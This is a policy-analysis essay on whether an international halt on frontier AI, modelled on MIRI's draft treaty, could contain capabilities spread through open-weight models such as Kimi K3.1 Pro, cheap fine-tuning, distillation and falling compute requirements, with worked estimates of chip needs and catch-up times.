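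If Moonshot removed K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, the copies already downloaded would keep working. They are also easy to store and share. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives the model's size as 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Licences restrict some users. A company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and earns more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can enforce this against a company it can sue, but hardly against a foreign government or an anonymous user. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use a released model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Safeguards do not prevent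 this, because people who have the weights can remove them.

Governments can ban the use of a released model, but they can't delete every copy. In the summer of 2026, when the White House seemed to be considering limits on Chinese models, a coalition of 200 smaller tech companies argued that restrictions would not stop the models from spreading, according to The Week's *AI*. The coalition was defending start-ups that use these models, but its argument is hard to dispute. China's commerce ministry seems to agree, since the export controls it proposed in October exempt technology that developers have already released openly, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

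### What users can add to a released model

A model's scores on its release date understate the minimum capability its weights provide, because users can improve the model afterwards. The easiest way is to give it tools, such as web search. In Moonshot's tests, K3.1 Pro correctly answered 51.1% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 70.0% with them. Three closed American models in the same comparison gained 4 to 8 points. Some of K3.1 Pro's gain may have come from finding answers online.

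Fine-tuning can also be very cheap. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model with just 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. Then they dropped the questions that Qwen models could already answer and sampled from 50 subjects, favouring long traces. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s:

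16 chips × 26/60 hours ≈ 7 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $14. The figure excludes the Gemini traces and the experiments with other sets of examples.

Muennighoff and colleagues also made the model reason for longer, using a method they called budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake.

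| | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1's data | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

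On AIME, the 1,000 examples produced about half the gain that DeepSeek got from 800,000. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and budget forcing raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 17. The benefit leveled off as the software added "Wait" more times.

Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the 1,000, and nearly half of the 1,000 traces ended in a wrong answer. These results also suggest that the training mostly taught Qwen to use abilities it already had. If so, a released model can have much more ability than its first test scores show. The choice of examples still mattered, since 1,000 chosen at random worked much worse. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, s1 stayed well behind o1-preview, which fits the earlier evidence that this kind of training adds skills more than knowledge.

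s1 also depended on a stronger teacher, Gemini. However, Muennighoff and colleagues published their examples as well as the model. A developer that lost access to Gemini could still train on those traces, so published training data raise the floor too.

### Products built on Chinese models

Reinforcement learning on a released model can go further than s1's fine-tuning. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in the same software that its customers use.

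Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Cursor calls these results comparable to those of the best systems at the time.

When Cursor trained a model with reinforcement learning, the model's average score rose, and so did the number of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If that were so, the average score would rise but the second number would stay flat. Cursor's result suggests that a released model's abilities don't set a firm limit on what others can build from it, although the evidence comes from one company and covers only programming.

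Harvey, an American legal software company backed by OpenAI, built its first model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet met every grading criterion on 19.7% of the tasks in a benchmark of long legal work, compared with 10.8% for K3. Fireworks AI, Harvey's training partner, puts the cost per attempted task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3 in its own *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. At those success rates, the cost per successful task fell from about $52 with K3 to $30 with Tenet. These are the companies' own figures, and Tenet still missed at least one criterion on about four tasks in five.

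Many American companies adopt Chinese models to save money. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in July that it was switching to them to cut costs (Los Angeles Times, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025). American and Chinese developers also borrow from each other (Hsiao, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, 2026).

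These improvements need far less compute than training a model from scratch. Even R1's reinforcement learning, which was much larger than s1's fine-tuning, took only 147,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 750 chips. A halt that only prevented large pretraining runs would still allow such work.

### How many chips a released model needs

The chips normally have to hold all of a model's parameters in memory. For DeepSeek's V3 or R1 at one byte per parameter:

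671 billion parameters × 1 byte = 671 GB

A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory (80 GB per chip), slightly too little for the model, but one with eight H200s has 1,128 GB (141 GB per chip), which is enough. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes about 336 GB and fits on either server, but this usually causes some loss of quality.

| | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips | 141 GB chips |
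|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | 4 | 336 GB | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 | 40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 | 10 |

These minimums leave little or no room for the cache that stores earlier text. A server of eight H200s has 457 GB left after loading V3 at 8 bits. A text of 128,000 tokens needs a 9 GB cache, so the server could handle about 50 such texts at once, or fewer after allowing for other working memory.

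Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, so one server with eight of them can hold K3 at 4 bits. A copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will have 144 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ten of them would have just enough memory to hold K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, so a country without Nvidia chips could run it.

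Serving many users takes far more chips. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so at two operations for each of them, a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. If an H100 reaches 10% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second while generating text:

10¹⁴ / (2.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 480 tokens per second

An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second would then need about a tenth of a chip. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 could run about 600 agents, and 100,000 agents would need around 10,000 chips. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, mainly because it depends on how efficiently the software uses the chips. It also leaves out the computation needed for processing long prompts.

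Some released models run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. A copy of the August 2025 analysis on Longterm Wiki gives a delay of 6 to 12 months, using a gaming card costing under $2,500. The analysis covers models with up to 40 billion parameters, which take up to 20 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It also warns that the real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

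The minimum is therefore lower for someone with one gaming card than for someone with a data centre. By November 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on such a card, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, while K3.1 Pro scored 47.

### The strongest open models of late 2026

K3.1 Pro's main rivals among open models include Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The scores below come from a comparison Moonshot published alongside K3.1 Pro.

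| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| ExploitGym (cyberattacks) | 20.7 | not given | 15.0 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

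K3.1 Pro matches the closed models on some programming tests and is far behind on others. Independent results are less favourable. It ranked first among open models but 13th overall in Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for real work. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released four days after K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, K3 was less than three points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so only part of the increase in the gap is real. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, slightly more than the four to eight months that seemed reasonable for open models in 2026.

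K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can improve a model it has already released. Moonshot started from K3, replaced some of its attention layers with more efficient ones and trained it with a large amount of reinforcement learning. In Agent Arena, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3.

### Whether developers are moving away from open release

Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without publishing the weights, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing the weights of smaller Qwen models, so the Qwen4-Max launch is weak evidence of a new policy.

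The Chinese government could have a larger effect. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights of very capable models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers any model that meets one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
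- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But K3 and K3.1 Pro exceed the parameter threshold, and future flagships probably will too. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The newspaper also interprets the draft more narrowly, as applying only to models trained on "important data", information that could harm national security or social stability if it leaked.

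The draft may not stop open releases. The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let developers publish once they had registered. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 20 days after the announcement, while a temporary registration requirement was in force. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. Webster thinks China has yet to decide how to balance openness and control.

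Developers have also begun to weaken the cyber abilities of the models they publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this with Hy4 and Moonshot with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training. On its own test, the released model solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Such restrictions lower the minimum cyber ability available from released models, but only slightly on this test.

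American companies could replace some of what China stopped releasing. Nvidia and Reflection, an American start-up, both published models for business use in October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. But American open models are usually much smaller. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion. These figures come from a Hugging Face report cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. According to the same report, some of the larger American models were built on Chinese models or used other material from Chinese developers.

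Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu all published strong open models between August and late November, so there had been no general retreat from open release. But the best open models now depend on a few Chinese companies and on a government that has given itself a way to stop their release.

### What a halt could still control

A halt could not remove weights that have already been released, but it could limit their use by restricting chips. However, inspectors would struggle to find every group of 18 or 64 chips among the millions in the world, let alone every gaming card. A government determined to run K3.1 Pro could therefore almost certainly do so.

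Large-scale use of a released model is easier to prevent than small-scale use. By the estimate above, 750 H100s could run about 7,000 K3.1 Pro agents, which might be enough for a serious hacking campaign or a research programme. Millions of agents would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and data centres of that size are hard to hide. Limits on chips could therefore keep a released model from transforming a country's economy, but they would do little to stop a small group from using it for one dangerous project.

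A released model also goes out of date. It lacks information about software, research or events after its training data end, unless someone supplies that information or trains the model further. Web search can supply much of what is missing, and some dangerous tasks require little knowledge of recent events. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The model could presumably use the published fix to locate the flaw.

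Staleness helps defenders in this kind of case because they can prepare for a model whose abilities no longer change. If Firefox's developers shortened the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, the same model would have less time to produce a useful attack. The model would lose value more slowly for other uses, such as writing code or analysing documents.

The level of this minimum depends heavily on when a halt begins. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that V3, released in December 2024, matched a closed model from almost ten months earlier. In June 2026, the best open model was about three months behind closed models. A halt in 2024 would therefore have left a lower minimum than one in June 2026, both in absolute terms and relative to the frontier.

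Announcing a halt in advance could raise the minimum further by giving developers a reason to release models before the halt starts. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft rules create the same incentive to publish large models quickly, because models that are already public would be exempt.

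## What the three routes would yield under a halt

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows what a halt might look like. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet and describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

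### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
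| Owning a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit for new models is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a group without a registered cluster would find it hard to break the ban. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would break it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find, while sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000.

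The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across many small sites. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which may be few enough for officials to track.

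The draft has no separate rule on distillation. It counts generating data as a training method, so a run above 10²² FLOP could use a teacher's output only if the technical body had approved the method. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below that level, to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples.

Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, but that a treaty could still prevent large modifications to them. This is why further training has its own limit.

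These rules would not bind states outside the coalition, but members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The coalition could also stop them from renting chips or using members' models over the internet. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would authorise sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the facilities.

### How long a fixed limit would hold

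Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would work only temporarily without limits on research. They use the older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate, inspectors would each year have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before to keep the same capability out of reach, and ordinary consumer computers could eventually train a dangerous model. A month after publishing the draft, Scher estimated the rate at 16× to 60×, and MIRI now forecasts about 20×. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agrees that 3× is too low but thinks Scher's analysis overestimates the rate. He reads the results as showing roughly 10× to 30×.

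Suppose the coalition wants to keep everyone from training a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the halt began. This is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and it is 500 times the limit for new models. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce that model after:

t = ln 500 / ln g

The table also gives the time until 16 H100s, or a single one, could supply enough compute in a year to reach the same capability.

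| Yearly gain *g* | 10²⁴ FLOP | A year on 16 H100s (5 × 10²³ FLOP) | A year on one H100 (3 × 10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9.0 years | 10.0 years | 14.0 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 6.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 20× | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the last column shows roughly when a few home computers would be enough. That column is the least reliable, because some efficiency gains may work only in large training runs.

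The coalition could lower its limits, and the draft lets the head of the technical body do so immediately for 30 days. This could work for a while if training efficiency improves 3× a year. At 20× a year, the registration size would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within a year. After two years, the ban on training new models would have to start at 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in two days. MIRI's newer estimate therefore supports restricting research much more strongly than the draft does.

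### Whether efficiency would keep improving

All these rates come from years when training runs grew, companies published methods and better teacher models kept appearing. A halt would end much of this.

Developers would first lose their large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. A developer would have to test such a method at many scales to find its value. Coalition members could not legally try an unlisted method above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's published experiments with models of about 230 billion parameters would have been illegal, since each run took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP. A state outside the treaty could complete one of these runs in about a day with 1,000 H100s.

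If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress also came from using existing methods in larger runs. That part would end when compute stopped growing.

The research restrictions would cut outsiders off from new methods that members now publish. But a state outside the coalition might not need many people to continue the work. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper and 168 on the one for Kimi K2, and a halt would leave many experienced researchers looking for jobs. The draft notes this problem and cites a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

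Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data might account for most software progress. Better data may also be harder to control than better algorithms. The draft covers data selection, but a small team can filter text and test the result in small training runs, and inspectors would probably struggle to notice.

The end of new teacher models could slow progress considerably. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an estimate that running a model of a given quality becomes about 3× more efficient each year, and argues that distillation explains most of this gain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation and to training small models on unusually large amounts of text. Both claims are about running models, so they do not show how much distillation reduces training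 compute. But if small models have been improving because their teachers improved, a halt would remove one of the main causes of their progress.

Progress would probably continue for a year or two while known methods spread, then slow. If the compute needed fell 10× in the first year and 2× a year after that, the 500-fold fall would take 6.6 years, compared with 2.7 years at a steady 10× a year. These rates are guesses, but they illustrate how a halt that also restricts research could hold for more than twice as long.

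A single discovery could shorten that. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute. Limits on chips would do little to help anyone detect either kind of advance beforehand.

States outside the treaty also have no reason to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical run at the start, 10,000 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Their owner would need only a fourfold efficiency gain to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. That gain would take 15 months if efficiency improves 3× a year and less than six months if it improves 20× a year, plus the time for training.

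It would not be difficult today to find 10,000 chips outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's national shares imply that about 18% of recently added AI compute is outside the two countries. If that share holds for the world's whole stock, it amounts to about 3 million H100-equivalents, although American companies own some of them. The treaty's success would therefore depend more on which countries joined, and on what happened to the chips of those that did not, than on the exact training limit. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a US–China agreement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

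### Learning from a teacher that has stopped improving

If followers depend on the leader's models, stopping the leader might stop them too. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the speedboat towing it but never overtakes it. On this view, the United States could slow down without China passing it. *America First*, a Substack essay, considers whether slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty. It notes that some people both warn that China could overtake the United States and claim that China progresses by copying American models, which seems inconsistent.

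Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think that if the United States paused unilaterally, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and developers who had not agreed to stop would continue towards superintelligence.

A simple model shows what this disagreement depends on. Let *D* be the gap between leader and follower, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader gains *r* points a year. The follower gains *p* points a year through its own work and a further *k* × *D* by learning from the leader, since a larger gap leaves more to learn. The gap then changes each year by:

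r − p − k × D

It stays constant when *D* = (*r* − *p*)/*k*. If the leader then stops completely, the follower reaches its level after:

t = ln(r / p) / k

where *r* is the leader's speed before it stopped. The frontier rose by about 14 points a year between GPT-5 and July 2026, and open models trailed it by an average of 8 points in early 2026. Very different followers could produce that same gap:

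| Follower's own progress before and after the halt | Time to reach the stopped leader | Speed after passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7 months | 14 points a year |
| 7 points a year | 9.5 months | 7 points a year |
| 2 points a year | 16 months | 2 points a year |
| None | Never | None |

In the first row, the follower learns nothing from the leader and covers the 8 points at its own speed. In the third row, six-sevenths of the follower's earlier progress came from the leader, yet it still catches up in 16 months. So the water-skier comparison strictly holds only for a follower that makes no progress of its own. A follower that depends more on the leader takes somewhat longer to catch up and then progresses much more slowly.

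The model overstates the follower's progress because it keeps *p* constant. A real halt would also reduce the follower's supply of chips and published research.

Chinese developers clearly make some progress of their own. Hindustan Times itself calls much of it homegrown and reports that over half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by NeurIPS conference papers, are of Chinese origin. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on Beren Millidge's blog, rejects the view that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. It says that text from frontier models is an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but not the main driver of Chinese progress.

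Followers would also keep the exchanges they had already collected, 180 million if Anthropic's count is right, and could reuse them whenever they trained a new base model. However, the collection contains only what the distillers asked for, and they would gain less from it as their own models approached Claude's level.

They might also keep access to existing models, since MIRI's draft allows companies to go on running them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* predicts that Chinese companies will keep abusing APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, even if the United States bans the practice. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports confident predictions that delayed or limited releases will soon end large-scale distillation. These claims are compatible, because a ban on misuse may not stop a determined customer, but nobody can send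 requests to a model that its developer keeps private. Under a halt, the best available teacher would therefore be weaker than the best model in existence, unless someone stole the weights.

Developers could still distill from open-weight models whatever the coalition did about APIs. These models also provide the full reasoning and token probabilities that most commercial services withhold.

The kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero would let a student model improve beyond a frozen teacher in mathematics and programming. It would be less reliable for tasks such as policy analysis, where the teacher would have to grade the answers.

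Distillers now avoid much of the cost of reinforcement learning, but they would have to bear it themselves once they had learned all they could from the teacher model. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese companies see a similar problem with AI systems that build their own successors, because such systems may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. Stopping the leader would therefore probably slow its followers, especially those with few chips, but it would not hold them at the leader's level.

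### Starting from released weights

An outsider could start from a model that is already trained. If the earlier guess for Kimi K3 is right, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times what the draft would allow for a new model. Anyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3, already benefits from that compute.

The draft's limit on memory would restrict the use of the largest models more than its limit on computing power would. K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and sixteen H100s have only 1,280 GB, so any group of chips that can hold the model would have to be in a monitored facility. A small group that wanted to avoid inspectors would be limited to models like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That model needs about 800 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a server with eight H200s, which the draft would leave unregistered.

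Members of the coalition could still improve released models considerably. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train K3.1 Pro on 160 billion tokens:

10²³ / (6 × 104 billion parameters) ≈ 160 billion tokens

That is 37 times as many tokens as were in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1's training. R1's own final training took 41,000 GPU-hours, or at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP at the speed V3's chips reached, so it too would have been small enough for inspectors to approve. The limit would stop much larger reinforcement learning runs.

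Matching the closed frontier would take far more compute. The best open models trailed it by four to eight months in 2026, which is equivalent to 3 to 9 times the training compute under the capability equation used earlier. Multiplying K3's training compute by 3 to 9 gives 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a new frontier model trained with 2026 methods. That would take 6 to 18 months on 10,000 H100s and 7 to 20 years on 750. If efficiency later improved tenfold, training on 750 H100s would take eight months to two years.

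These figures are for training a new model from scratch. More reinforcement learning on K3.1 Pro could close part of the gap with much less compute, but nobody has shown how large a part.

Released models might also help outsiders do AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research substantially. They warned that if such systems existed, a treaty would have to control running models as well as training them. By May 2026, Anthropic was writing that frontier models increasingly conduct AI research. If that becomes true of released models too, an outsider could use its chips to run models as researchers, and interviews with human scientists would not reveal what those models were working on.

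### Catching up and overtaking

Under a halt, an outsider *catches up* when it reaches a capability that some model had before the halt, and *overtakes* when it goes further than any pre-halt model. Followers have mostly shown that they can catch up, with help from existing methods, teacher models and weights. Much less of that help is available beyond the frontier.

This distinction limits what the erosion example shows. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built, but the 3× to 60× rates describe how quickly the compute needed for known capabilities falls. They can't be used to predict when 10²⁴ FLOP could produce something new. The limits might therefore prevent superintelligence for much longer than the table suggests. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If a model just short of that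 level already exists when the halt starts, an outsider would only have to surpass it slightly to reach that level.

Anthropic holds that chips remain decisive, and its *2028* paper calls talent, data and algorithms "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic also argues that better algorithms come mainly from experiments that need many chips. If that is right, an outsider with few chips should make slow progress past the frontier.

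The argument is a weaker reason to expect slow catch-up. Anthropic predicts that the United States could establish a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes that give China chips and access to American models. Chinese developers would still reach each new American capability a year or two later. If they kept up that pace during a halt, they would reach the level where the frontier had stopped in about a year or two. Anthropic's prediction, however, was about competition rather than a halt.

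Because chips matter so much, a member that openly broke the treaty may also be a greater threat than an outsider with few chips. The member could have 100,000 H100s in one monitored data centre. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place allows such a fast breakout, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to prevent it.

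The argument that AI spreads too easily for any halt to work has partial support from Interconnects' prediction about API abuse and from the claim by the coalition of 200 smaller tech companies that restrictions would not stop Chinese models from spreading. Neither was about an international halt, but both are strong evidence that a treaty could not take existing capabilities away from determined users. They provide little evidence about whether those users could build something better without large numbers of chips.

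The spread of AI can also be an argument for an agreement. Lawfare argues that if Chinese developers are now as good as American ones, the two countries should race less, because neither has a lead it can count on keeping.

Models that their developers never offer to the public could provide better evidence about overtaking. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview. If a Chinese developer matched its abilities before any similar model became publicly available, that would show substantial progress without a model at that level to distil. If the developer instead lagged for a long time, then improved rapidly once such a model went on sale, that would suggest it depended on distillation. ByteDance's position relative to its rivals after it gave up distillation could provide similar evidence, if the company published enough about its compute and training data.

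Researchers could also test this directly with a variant of Dwarkesh Patel and Han's experiment that combines recipes with teachers from different years, keeping compute and the original text constant. If newer recipes kept producing better students from an old teacher, and some of those students outperformed the teacher on new kinds of problems, progress would probably continue under a halt. If the students improved only when the teacher did, the water-skier comparison would look much stronger.
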